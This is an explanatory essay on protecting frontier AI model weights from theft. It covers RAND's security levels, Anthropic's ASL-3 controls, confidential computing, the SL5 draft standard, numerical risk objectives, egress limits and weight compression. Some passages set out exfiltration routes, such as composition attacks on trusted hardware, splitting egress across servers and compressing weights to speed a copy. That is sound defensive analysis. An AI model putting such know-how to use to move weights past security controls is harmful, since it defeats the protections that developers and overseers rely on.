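When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for the first time. The company had not ruled out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 security standard is separate from RAND's SL3 but is meant to stop similar attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It does not cover insiders who can access the systems that process the weights.

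Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Only approved programs can run on company devices, which Anthropic expected to block less sophisticated malware. Changes to sensitive code need extra review and a cryptographic signature that shows who made them. The company also began to limit how much data could leave the systems that held the weights.

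If criminals hijacked an Anthropic researcher's laptop, they would first have to get their code past the list of approved programs. They would then have to get a second employee to approve their access, or wait until the researcher had permission and act before it expired. After that, Anthropic would depend on its monitoring and on its limits on outgoing data, which it called preliminary. RAND's SL3 should stop the criminals earlier, because even an approved researcher can't simply read the weights. Anthropic didn't describe an equivalent restriction, although it published only some of its controls.

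In other respects, Anthropic had gone further than SL3. It had at least early versions of strict lists of approved programs and limits on all outgoing data, both of which RAND's team put at SL4.

Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range its own standard expected. It required partners that host its models to have equivalent protections. It also said it was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. The exceptions and bypasses matter more than the number of controls, because an attacker who finds one bypass may be able to avoid that control completely.

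### RAND's 2026 control set

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, gives developers a more detailed list of 262 proposed controls against organised cybercrime and insiders, the same attackers as in the 2024 study. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. In the 2024 study, about 30 of the 38 vectors were feasible for attackers up to OC3, so the scope appears similar, though the two studies may use different cut-offs for feasibility.

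The controls are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal computer systems. Many of its entries are short requirements with blanks for each organisation to fill in. One requires two people to authorise certain actions, which the organisation chooses. For model weights, these actions might include making a new copy or changing the interface code.

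The 2024 benchmark listed only about 100 measures for SL1 to SL3, but some were very broad. One was the whole insider programme, and another was to implement an entire NIST standard for government contractors. The increase to 262 probably comes more from splitting measures into smaller ones than from adding protection. Smaller measures are useful because a manager can assign each one to somebody and an auditor can check it.

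In 2024, RAND's team organised the measures under its own headings instead of NIST's to make the AI-specific parts clearer. But security staff and auditors already know NIST's catalogue, and Anthropic was drawing on it by 2025. The catalogue will probably help least with problems that ordinary computer systems don't have, such as a loss function that leaks weights. For those problems, a lot depends on how well RAND adapted the catalogue.

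RAND aimed for controls that a developer could introduce step by step within six to 12 months, though a company that has neglected SL2 would presumably need longer. A developer that wants the controls in place before it has a dangerous model would have to start months earlier, based on a forecast of its next model's capabilities. Anthropic did something like this in 2025. It judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't need ASL-3 but expected that a later model might, so it prepared the protections before it knew whether Claude Opus 4 required them.

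## What levels 4 and 5 add, and whether they can be reached

SL3 relies on two independent layers so that one unknown software flaw, or zero-day, can't expose the weights. That may stop a gang with one or two zero-days, but a state may have dozens. RAND listed access to zero-days "at scale" as a separate attack vector because an attacker with 50 is a very different problem from an attacker with two. An attacker with 50 may be able to break the interface around the weights, the limit on outgoing data, and the monitoring software that would raise the alarm.

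States can collect software flaws in ways that criminals can't. Chinese law requires people who find a zero-day to tell the government before telling the company responsible for the product. The American government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows about or keep them for its own use. These flaws can stay useful for years. An earlier RAND study found a median of five years between an exploit developer finding a flaw and an outsider finding the same one.

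States can also attack through the developer's suppliers and staff. The CIA and German intelligence once secretly owned Crypto AG, a company that sold encryption machines, and weakened its machines so that even customers who used them correctly could be exposed. RAND's experts gave a criminal gang at most a 20% chance of getting a spy hired, a standard state operation 40–60%, and a top-priority state operation more than 80%.

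At SL4, the developer therefore builds the rule into the equipment at the points that matter most, rather than relying on software and general-purpose hardware. For example, a cable that can carry data only very slowly limits outgoing data even if the software meant to do so has a flaw or someone with the right password changes its settings.

### The measures at each level

| Measure | SL4 | SL5 |
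|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | Protected machines with a few defined connections to the outside | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that can't output the weights |
| Outgoing data | Hardware limit, for example 5% of the model's size a year | At most 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
| Hardware | Audited for security | Key parts formally verified; in-house or from highly trusted suppliers |
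| Software | Approved programs only, after a thorough review | In-house or from an extremely reliable source |
| Physical access | Neither one person nor two can get in without further approval | Nobody works alone; several armed guards at all times |
| Independent layers | Four | Eight |

The protected machines at SL4 may be a single server or a whole data centre. RAND's team doubted that a standard cloud contract could provide the protection SL4 requires. The developer needs at least a separate room for its hardware, away from windows, thin shared walls and other people's machines, to make eavesdropping harder.

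Everything that enters or leaves passes through specialised hardware, such as a chip that accepts a request, returns the model's answer and does little else. An attacker can't simply install a program on it. Security logs leave through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so an intruder can't edit them once they're sent. Changes to the interface's code wait at least 24 hours for approval, which prevents an attacker who has hijacked several employees' laptops from proposing and approving a change overnight.

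At SL4, anyone with direct access to the weights goes through a programme like the one the US Department of Defense runs for people who work with nuclear weapons. The developer also vets its investors, who might otherwise press for weaker security. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have hands-on experience of state-level hacking, and it can veto product decisions. To test whether the isolation works, the team also places software among the protected machines that keeps trying to copy itself to the internet.

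At SL5, staff inspect every device on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes and swapped cables. People who handle sensitive material get physical protection because a state might threaten them. Nobody can recover a lost encryption key, since any recovery system would give attackers another way in. If the public service fails, it stays offline until staff can fix it without breaking a security rule.

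SL5 requires formal verification of key hardware, which is a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. This is stronger than testing because it covers every possible input, but it proves only the properties in the specification. For example, a proof that a circuit never sends the weights down a wire doesn't rule out leaks through its radio emissions. SL5 therefore also requires that outside connections have added noise and delays, and that the model's computing time not depend on the values of its weights.

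The extra layers greatly reduce the risk of theft if they are independent. If an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking each layer, the chance of breaking all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. But if there is also a 5% chance that a single flaw or a bribed administrator defeats every layer at once, going from four layers to eight lowers the total chance only from about 11% to just over 5%. A developer that wants eight layers will presumably find it hard to avoid sharing a supplier, a chip or an administrator between some of them.

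### How confidential computing protects weights in use

A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and in transit over a network. But a processor has to decrypt them to use them, and on an ordinary machine anyone who controls the operating system can then read them from memory. To prevent this, SL4 calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read.

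The protection starts at the factory, where the manufacturer gives the chip a secret key that identifies it. When the chip starts up, it records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a protected key. The developer's systems can check this signature remotely, a process called attestation. They send nothing sensitive unless the chip is genuine and running the approved software.

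RAND's team set further conditions for weights. The TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never release it. It must run only code that the developer has audited and signed, and that code may output only the model's answers. An intruder who took over the rest of the server would then find only encrypted weights.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for production use on AI chips. In 2026, the leaders Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing fourth among AI security priorities.

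RAND's team wanted the TEE to withstand physical attacks, but noted that the AI chips of 2024 didn't. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reported that commercial chip makers still left physical attacks out of their threat models. This weakness matters most against the attackers SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop, who may well have someone inside the data centre. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation also depends on a TEE in the server's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights on the AI chip. Large models run on many chips at once, so the links between the chips need encryption too.

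Signed code can also leak the weights. One approved operation might copy a block of memory and another might send a block to the user. Each is harmless when used as intended, but together they could export the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and found that current products had no defence against it. The chip could check that operations run in an approved order, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into larger ones and check those in advance. This doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

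Confidential computing also can't protect against a backdoor planted in the chip during manufacturing, or against an attacker who trains an imitation of the model on its answers.

### A sealed device for the weights

SL5's isolated network suits training and research that reads the weights directly, but not a public service, which has to exchange data with customers constantly. For public services, RAND's team proposed an AI version of the hardware security module, a sealed device that holds encryption keys and uses them without revealing them. The organisations that certify websites' identities keep their most important keys in hardware security modules.

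The AI version would hold the entire model. It could answer requests and do limited fine-tuning, but both its circuits and its software would prevent it from outputting the weights. A tamper-proof case would protect the weights if someone stole the device or tried to open it. If the developer couldn't train a model inside such devices, it would load the finished weights into them on the isolated network, and no other storage holding the weights could leave that network.

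The main obstacle is size. An encryption key takes up at most a few thousand bytes, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes and runs on many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND's team knew of no working example, and didn't know how a developer should copy weights to more devices when demand rises or how to stop a thief from reconstructing the weights from the corrections exchanged during fine-tuning.

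The July 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranks a "tamper-proof secure weight module" (SWM) eighth in importance. It defines the SWM as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse, and lists designing and building one as work still to be done. The SWM's purpose is close to that of RAND's sealed device, and Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 study, is also a senior author of the agenda. The ranking is good evidence that people in the field want such hardware, but not that anyone can make it work for a frontier model.

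### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. About 100 people work on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The group published the first draft of the standard in March 2026 and updated it in June. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to.

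The draft contains 43 controls in 10 families, written as additions to NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Ten of the controls mostly refer to existing NIST guidance on suppliers. The draft is deliberately incomplete, and later versions will add the many ordinary controls that SL5 also requires.

Thiergart and colleagues began with buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest. Radio shielding is hard to add to a finished data centre. A chip maker has to include security features before a design goes to manufacturing, so a developer that asks too late must wait for a later chip. Building a team to vet and monitor staff also takes time.

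In the draft's design, the developer's most sensitive work takes place on a network with no connection to the internet. "Weight enclaves" within that network hold the weights and the systems that use them directly. Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI models try out new code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers require an encrypted drive.

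Every room with access to the network meets the applicable US government rules for handling its most sensitive intelligence. The rooms have shielded walls, no wireless devices, and double doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee. The racks that process the weights must have shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, though Thiergart and colleagues say they aren't sure this much is necessary.

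The draft is written mainly for a developer whose AI models do much of the research on their successors. Such a developer may get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. SL5 is easier to design for internal use because the network has no public service, but this design doesn't provide for customers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, had listed "can inference be continued at all at SL5" as an open question. Until something like the sealed device exists, a developer that follows the draft would probably have to sell a less dangerous model and use its best one only internally.

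### What the measures cost in research speed

Popular machine learning software depends on so many other programs that RAND's team thought it would probably fail a strict security review. To reach SL4, a developer would therefore have to put great effort into securing that software or write its own.

Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, argued that the government's usual methods would not work for AI companies at SL5. A large share of their technical staff are not US citizens, and American security clearances take too long. Governments also divide secret work into compartments, so that people learn only what their task requires, and she thought this would reduce a research company's productivity far too much. Leading engineers also don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. Her figures for foreign staff were informal estimates, but the argument doesn't depend on the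 exact share.

The 2026 draft includes measures meant to reduce these burdens. Engineers can work from a secure office in San Francisco with an encrypted link to a distant data centre. The developer vets its own staff in five tiers instead of waiting for government clearances, and researchers can still run experimental code outside the enclaves.

The secure office may help less than it seems to, because it is subject to the same access rules as the data centre. Anyone below the top tier needs a continuous escort from someone in that tier, so a developer would have to either vet most of its researchers to the standard for people who look after the weights or have them escorted all day. A separate document sets out the tiers in detail and may relax this rule, but as drafted, it would be very hard for a large research team to work under.

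Thiergart and colleagues accept that the draft could also make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres, because the sites need to exchange updates and the draft doesn't allow direct network connections between enclaves. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that staff could carry each day's updates between sites on drives. They are also asking for evidence on whether long-distance links can be made safe enough, and say that new evidence may change the requirements.

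Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that developers can prepare for SL5 without adopting it, and that developing secure hardware and building a test site doesn't in itself slow anyone's research. This is true, but a developer that later switches to SL5 will still work more slowly, probably when its rivals are close behind. The better argument for preparing is that an unprepared developer would face the same slowdown after first waiting years for the buildings and chips.

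### Whether SL5 is achievable

RAND's team wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. This judgement, which Anthropic has since used in its own policy, was about the technology of the time. The team left out solutions that required new research or whose feasibility was unknown, so they thought the remaining work was mostly development.

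The 2026 draft gives less reason for confidence on this point. Training data comes from outside and may contain material that sabotages a model. Thiergart and colleagues say only breakthroughs in detection would fully solve this. They also don't know whether private vetting can be good enough or whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

Some history supports the experts who told RAND that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Several American intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security, and SL5 protection must be equivalent to what the US government requires for its top secrets. RAND's experts also gave a top-priority operation a 60–80% chance of getting into an isolated network.

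That score, though, describes one step of a theft against a company with otherwise basic defences. Intelligence files are much smaller than a frontier model, and an attacker who reaches the weights still has to move terabytes through hardware that lets very little data out. Isolation may therefore work better for weights than it has for documents. It would protect research secrets less well because, as Thiergart points out, they can be a few lines of code. Limiting outgoing data also does not stop sabotage.

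A commercial test can't settle the disagreement, because no company can hire an attacker with a state's resources. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and deception. The developer would learn what to fix from any attack that succeeded, but a failed attack would be encouraging rather than conclusive, since another state may have methods that these agencies lack.

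These exercises are part of a national sprint that Nevo wants the White House to coordinate over two to three years. He argues that companies won't do enough alone, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fall behind their rivals if they spend heavily on security. Under his plan, the government would fund tools for rewriting insecure software and proving it correct. It would also share some of its tamper-protection technology with chip designers and develop ways to screen AI staff, which might require changes to employment law.

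The largest part of the plan is a set of highly secure data centres. After a feasibility study, the government would set up small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train them from scratch. These sites would test the technology and could store a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was too dangerous for the developer's existing security. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories.

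Thiergart's group also thinks developers may need the government's help, because the strongest network encryption devices and the US military's trusted chip suppliers are normally available only to the government and its contractors. The drawback is that the developer would depend more on its own government. A government-owned data centre may be the best protection against a foreign state, but it offers much less protection against the government itself.

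## Stating the objective by attacker, by list of controls or by number

Part of the disagreement over SL5 may come from RAND's definition, which doesn't specify what share of top-priority operations a developer should stop or how many years it should hold out. Two experts could therefore expect the same number of thefts and still disagree about whether a developer had reached SL5.

A developer can state a security objective by naming the attacker it means to stop, as RAND did, by listing the measures it will take, or by giving a number, such as the highest acceptable chance of theft in a year. The examples below state one goal, roughly SL4, in each form. The attacker and the measures are RAND's, and the 5% is made up.

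| Form | Objective |
|---|---|
| By attacker | The developer will likely stop a standard operation by a leading foreign intelligence service (up to 100 skilled people, a year and $10 million) from copying the weights. |
| By list of controls | The developer will keep the weights on protected machines, run only approved programs on them, use hardware to limit outgoing data to 5% of the model's size a year, and maintain four independent layers of security. |
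| By number | The chance that anyone makes an unauthorised copy of the full weights will stay below 5% in any year. |

The three versions aren't equivalent. The first doesn't cover theft by a top-priority state operation, but the risk of such a theft counts towards the 5% in the third.

The number can also be a cost or a time. For example, a developer might promise that a thief would have to spend at least $10 million, or that copying the weights would take at least three months. The time is the easiest to check, because it depends mainly on the size of the model and how fast data can leave. The cost is much less reliable, because states can reuse exploits they already own.

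### Naming the attacker

A developer that defines its objective as stopping a particular attacker can choose its own methods but is responsible for the result. The objective also becomes harder to meet over time. If new tools let 100 people do what used to take 300, a developer that changes nothing will eventually fall short.

It is hard to prove that a developer has missed this kind of objective. After a theft, the developer can say that "likely" allows for some failures, or that the thieves must have been stronger than the attacker it promised to stop. Outsiders would need to know how many people and how much money the thieves had to settle this, and the victim of a state operation may never learn either. A trial attack gives clearer evidence because the developer knows the testers' budget and starting position. A developer that claims to stop an intelligence service will struggle to explain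 why a small team succeeded.

A developer can claim to meet the objective after hiring weak testers, or after judging its own defences adequate without a serious test. It can also exclude the attackers it finds hardest to stop. Anthropic openly excluded some insiders from ASL-3, but someone who knew only that ASL-3 resembles RAND's SL3 would probably assume that it covered them.

### Listing the controls

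A developer that commits to a list of controls promises actions instead of a result. An auditor can check RAND's 262 proposed controls for SL3 one at a time, and a missing control clearly breaks the commitment even if nobody has stolen anything. The developer also knows what to buy and when it has finished.

A developer can implement every control on a list and still lose the weights through a route the list doesn't cover. In *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had worked in formal security complained that documents defining security levels tend to equate security with enforcing a policy, even though perfect enforcement wouldn't help if nobody knew how to write a perfect policy.

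The same commenter also said that when they told organisations what a certain level of assurance required, the organisations often refused, then put in a much weaker substitute and called it equivalent. In the example above, a developer might decide that a hardware limit on outgoing data was too expensive, set the limit in software and record the requirement as met. An intruder with an administrator's password could then raise the limit.

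### Giving a number

When a developer states its objective as a number, outsiders can see how much risk it is willing to leave, which they can't see from a named attacker or a list of controls. But it is hard to show that the actual risk is higher than the number. If the weights are stolen in the first year of a 5% objective, that could be bad luck.

A theft would still be strong evidence against a very low estimate. Suppose a developer puts the annual chance of theft at 1% and a critic puts it at 20%. A theft is 20 times more likely if the critic is right, so it should move an undecided observer a long way towards the critic's estimate. A year without a theft is only about 1.2 times more likely if the developer is right, so it should change the observer's view very little.

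Events rarely show whether a developer has met the objective, so most of the argument will be about the estimate of the risk. A developer can meet the objective on paper by changing the assumptions behind that estimate, for example by leaving out bribery or assuming that its layers of security fail independently. In the earlier example of four layers, ignoring the chance of a shared flaw cuts the estimated risk from about 11% to 6% without any security work.

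### Why "likely" needs a number of attempts

Even if a developer stops 98% of attempts to steal its weights, the chance of at least one theft depends on how many attempts there are. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 2% chance per attempt and 20 attempts, that is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

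| Chance per attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |

RAND estimates that leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, so twenty serious attempts over a few years is plausible. To keep the total risk at 10%, the developer would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each attempt, which is a much stronger requirement than "likely".

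The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts on the same system aren't. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the system has a serious flaw, and that each attempt has a 20% chance of success if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. Averaged over both cases, each attempt still has a 2% chance of success, but the chance of at least one theft in 20 attempts is only about 10%, because repeated attempts don't help if there is no flaw.

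Attackers who avoid repeating themselves do better. Suppose the system has exactly one hole, equally likely to be in any of 50 places, and each attempt checks a new place. Any given attempt has a 2% chance of finding the hole, and 20 attempts have a 40% chance overall. That is the highest possible overall chance for 20 attempts at 2% each. The lowest is 2%, if they all succeed or fail together.

In these examples the average chance of success stays at 2% per attempt, but attackers also learn from their failures. If the chance starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of its value with each attempt, it reaches about 12% on the twentieth, and the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is roughly 70%. If the developer instead fixes something after every attempt, and the chance falls by a tenth of its value each time, that overall figure is about 16%. Making those fixes depends on noticing the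 attempts, which is least likely with the best attackers.

It's also unclear what counts as one attempt. A top-priority state operation can last for years and include hundreds of deceptive emails, several bribes and a break-in. A developer can avoid this problem by stating the chance of theft per year, however many attempts there are. Estimating that chance still requires predicting how many attackers will try, and that number will probably rise as the model becomes more valuable.

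### Why the chance of theft is hard to estimate

Other industries set numerical limits on how often disasters may happen. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Engineers can support such a figure with tests of individual parts and records from a very large number of flights.

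There is no comparable record for model weights. Suppose five frontier developers had each gone four years without a theft, a total of 20 developer-years. If the true chance of theft were 14% a year per developer, a clean record that long would still happen about one time in 20, so by the usual statistical standard it couldn't rule out any annual chance below about 14%. Supporting a claim of 1% a year would take around 300 developer-years without a theft.

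This assumes the developers would know about every theft. If only one theft in ten became public, all five developers could have had their weights stolen every year and there would still be a 12% chance that no theft was publicly known. The confirmed leaks, LLaMA and the Mistral model, don't help much either, because both got out through people who had permission to hold them.

Past failure rates are also a poor guide when someone is trying to cause the failure. Unlike aircraft parts, thieves look for the weakest point in a developer's security and change their methods when the developer fixes it. A record from older models is weak evidence of how hard states will try to steal a much more capable one.

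That leaves expert judgement, which is too coarse for this calculation. RAND's lowest feasibility score covers any chance of success up to 20%. An attack with a 0.5% chance and one with a 15% chance both score 1, but over 20 independent attempts the first has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once and the second about 96%. RAND's scores also describe progress towards the weights rather than complete thefts, so nobody can convert them directly into an annual chance of theft.

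### SaferAI's framework

Campos and colleagues wrote their framework mostly at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They start from how much harm is acceptable and use that to determine how much security a developer needs.

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Campos and colleagues would like this to combine a probability with an amount of harm per year. Where the harm is hard to measure, they accept the probability of a described scenario, such as a 10% annual chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process, but developers should publish their own until then.

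The developer then models how harm could happen, step by step, with expert estimates for each step. It uses this risk model to set pairs of thresholds, one for a key risk indicator (usually a measure of what the AI model can do) and one for a key control indicator (a measure of how well the protections work). When the AI model passes the first threshold, the protections must meet the second, and if they can't, development stops until they can. Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third.

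For theft, the control indicator measures what Campos and colleagues call containment. They prefer a continuous measure, but they let developers who can't set one use RAND's security levels, as long as outsiders audit them.

In the worked example, which is labeled fictional, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, must maintain RAND's SL3 to keep the annual chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The test score and the risk limit are both numbers, but SL3 has no stated annual chance of theft, so nobody can calculate from it whether the total risk is below 1%.

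The developer needs two more estimates to fill the gap. Suppose it allots half of its 1% to theft and the rest to misuse of the hosted model. If a stolen copy would lead to $500 million in damage a quarter of the time, the chance of theft has to stay below 0.5% ÷ 0.25, or 2% a year. These figures are also made up, but they show how a developer could derive a theft objective from its tolerance for harm, which would give it a reason to choose 2% over 5%.

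Campos and colleagues concede that it "remains challenging" to establish such links between capabilities and risks with current methods.

### What developers have stated

SaferAI then used the framework to score developers' published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) assessed 12 companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Three of the scores, which correspond roughly to the three forms of objective, measure how fully each policy stated its containment targets in words, how fully it stated them in numbers, and how well it described and justified its security measures.

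| Developer | Target in words | Target in numbers | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Cohere | 25% | 0% | 19% |
| G42 | 90% | 0% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 6% |
| Meta | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 0% | 49% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 0% | 40% |
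| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% |

SaferAI gave ten of the 12 companies a zero for setting a numerical target. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50%, for citing RAND's levels and matching them to capability thresholds. SaferAI's rule lets levels stand in for a continuous measure, but RAND's levels state the objective by attacker and don't include a probability of theft.

The other two columns often differ. Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages, down to particular encryption standards, but was less specific about what they should achieve. OpenAI described its measures for models with "High" capability in detail but declined to say what would count as sufficient containment. Meta set fairly clear targets but said very little about how it would meet them.

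Stelling and colleagues scored only how well the published policies fit SaferAI's own framework, so a company with strong security and a vague policy would score badly. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company, which got the highest score for a target stated in words. The scores cover policies from 2025, including one that Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

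Stelling and colleagues' main criticism is that, without measurable targets, outsiders can't easily judge whether a developer's planned protections are adequate or whether it has kept its promises. None of the 12 companies had set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity either, so none had published a figure from which it could derive a limit on the risk of theft.

### Whether the numbers would mean anything

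One objection to stating the objective as a number is that the precision would be spurious. A developer that promised to keep the annual chance of theft below 2% couldn't rule out a true figure of 1% or 10%. Readers might trust the 2% more than a word such as "likely", even though both would rest on the same guesses.

Stelling and colleagues accept part of this. They found that developers did worst on risk analysis in general, and suggest that the methods for doing it well may not exist yet. They also cite Holden Karnofsky's argument, made in support of Anthropic's 2026 policy, that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, if a developer has to stop work when its estimate of the risk of theft goes above 2%, the people making the estimate will be under heavy pressure to keep it below that threshold.

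Developers also have a legal reason to be vague, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published policy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create legal exposure, but regard that exposure as part of the accountability such policies are supposed to provide.

The objection is strong against using a number as proof of security, but weaker against using one as an objective. A developer that runs a dangerous model accepts some chance of theft whether or not it writes the figure down. Campos and colleagues argue that developers who leave it out still set a tolerance implicitly, but most outsiders can't see what it is. An upper limit can also be useful when risk estimates are imprecise. If one reviewer puts the annual risk at 3% and another at 15%, both can see that the current defences don't meet a 2% objective.

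### Combining the forms

A developer can avoid some of these problems by naming an attacker and stating how likely that attacker should be to fail over a given period. A second commenter in *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* did this for models that could make AI research ten times faster. They wanted a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights to have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years, and said this roughly corresponded to SL5.

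It is stricter than RAND's wording, which requires only a plausible claim. It still leaves a 10–20% chance of theft over two years, or about 5–11% a year if the risk is steady. If three states each made an independent effort of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27–49%. The commenter also thought developers might soon need something stronger, because a state could make an unprecedented effort to get such a model.

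The commenter from formal security replied that no measures could provide this protection. They had taken "top priority" to mean one of the Chinese state's three highest priorities of any kind, alongside its own survival. The other commenter had meant one of the year's three most important cyberattacks, and quoted RAND's definition of OC5. The commenter from formal security then withdrew part of the objection but still didn't think anyone could protect a file in constant use against OC5 for two years. Neither showed how they had reached their estimate, but once they agreed on the attacker, the number made it clear what they disagreed about.

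A fuller version would also state the number of operations and include a list of controls. For the SL4 goal at the start of this section, it might read:

*Over any 12 months, there is at least a 90% chance that nobody obtains an unauthorised copy of the full weights, even if leading states direct five standard (OC4) operations at the developer and some of them have an employee's help. The developer keeps the attached list of controls in place throughout, and gives independent reviewers its estimate and the reasoning behind it.*

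If the five operations are independent, the developer has to stop about 98% of them. If they all exploit the same flaw, a lower rate is enough, so the reasoning should account for how much the operations depend on each other.

This version still depends on expert judgement, and it doesn't cover a top-priority operation. But it gives outsiders several ways to show that the developer has fallen short without waiting for a theft. An auditor could find a control missing, or testers much weaker than an intelligence service could manage to reach the weights. Reviewers could reject the 90% figure because the developer had left out bribery or assumed that its layers of security couldn't share a flaw.

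## Limits on outgoing data and the time needed to copy a model

Reviewers can check one part of such an estimate with much less guesswork, which is how long a thief would need to get the file out. The copying time is

*T* = *S* / (*c* × *R*)

where *S* is the size of the weights, *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress them, and *R* is the rate at which data can leave without anyone noticing.

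Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the thief has a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, a common speed for a server in a data centre. If the thief can use the whole link unnoticed, copying the weights takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The developer can slow the thief down with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights in a given time. With a limit of 100 gigabytes a day, copying takes 20 days, or two days if the thief first compresses the weights tenfold. With the hardware limit that RAND gives as an example for SL4, 5% of the model's size a year, it would take 20 years, or two years with the same compression.

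The developer can measure *S* exactly but doesn't know how much data could leave unnoticed. An egress limit puts a ceiling on *R*, so the developer can at least calculate the shortest possible copying time for a given *c*. The limit has to apply to all outgoing data combined. If each of 20 servers may send 100 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls all of them can copy in one day what would take 20 days through one server.

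### Noticing the theft in time

A longer copying time only helps if the developer detects and stops the theft before the thief has the whole file. Suppose the staff take three days to notice an intruder and two more to close every route out. If the copy takes 20 days, the thief gets a quarter of the file, which is probably of little use. If compression cuts the copying time to two days, the thief finishes a day before anyone notices.

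*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) compares different speeds of theft. If 10,000 hijacked servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, the theft may be over before any person can react. A security team has a chance to stop a theft that takes days or weeks. If the theft takes months or years, the model may be out of date by the time the thief has all of it. An outdated model is less useful to a commercial rival, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after better models come out.

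Relying on noticing the intruder in time is also risky when the attacker is a state. RAND's team wrote that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a 20-day copying time may be far too short unless the developer monitors outgoing data.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, often by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. A thief can compress the weights much more, because the developer's versions have to work well as they are, while a thief can repair the damage later with extra training.

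Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* using two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, with about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compressed each model to three sizes, retrained it, and evaluated it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | Original score | Score after retraining |
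|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8× | 56.5% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14× | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28× | 56.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5× | 70.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7× | 70.5% | 61.2% |
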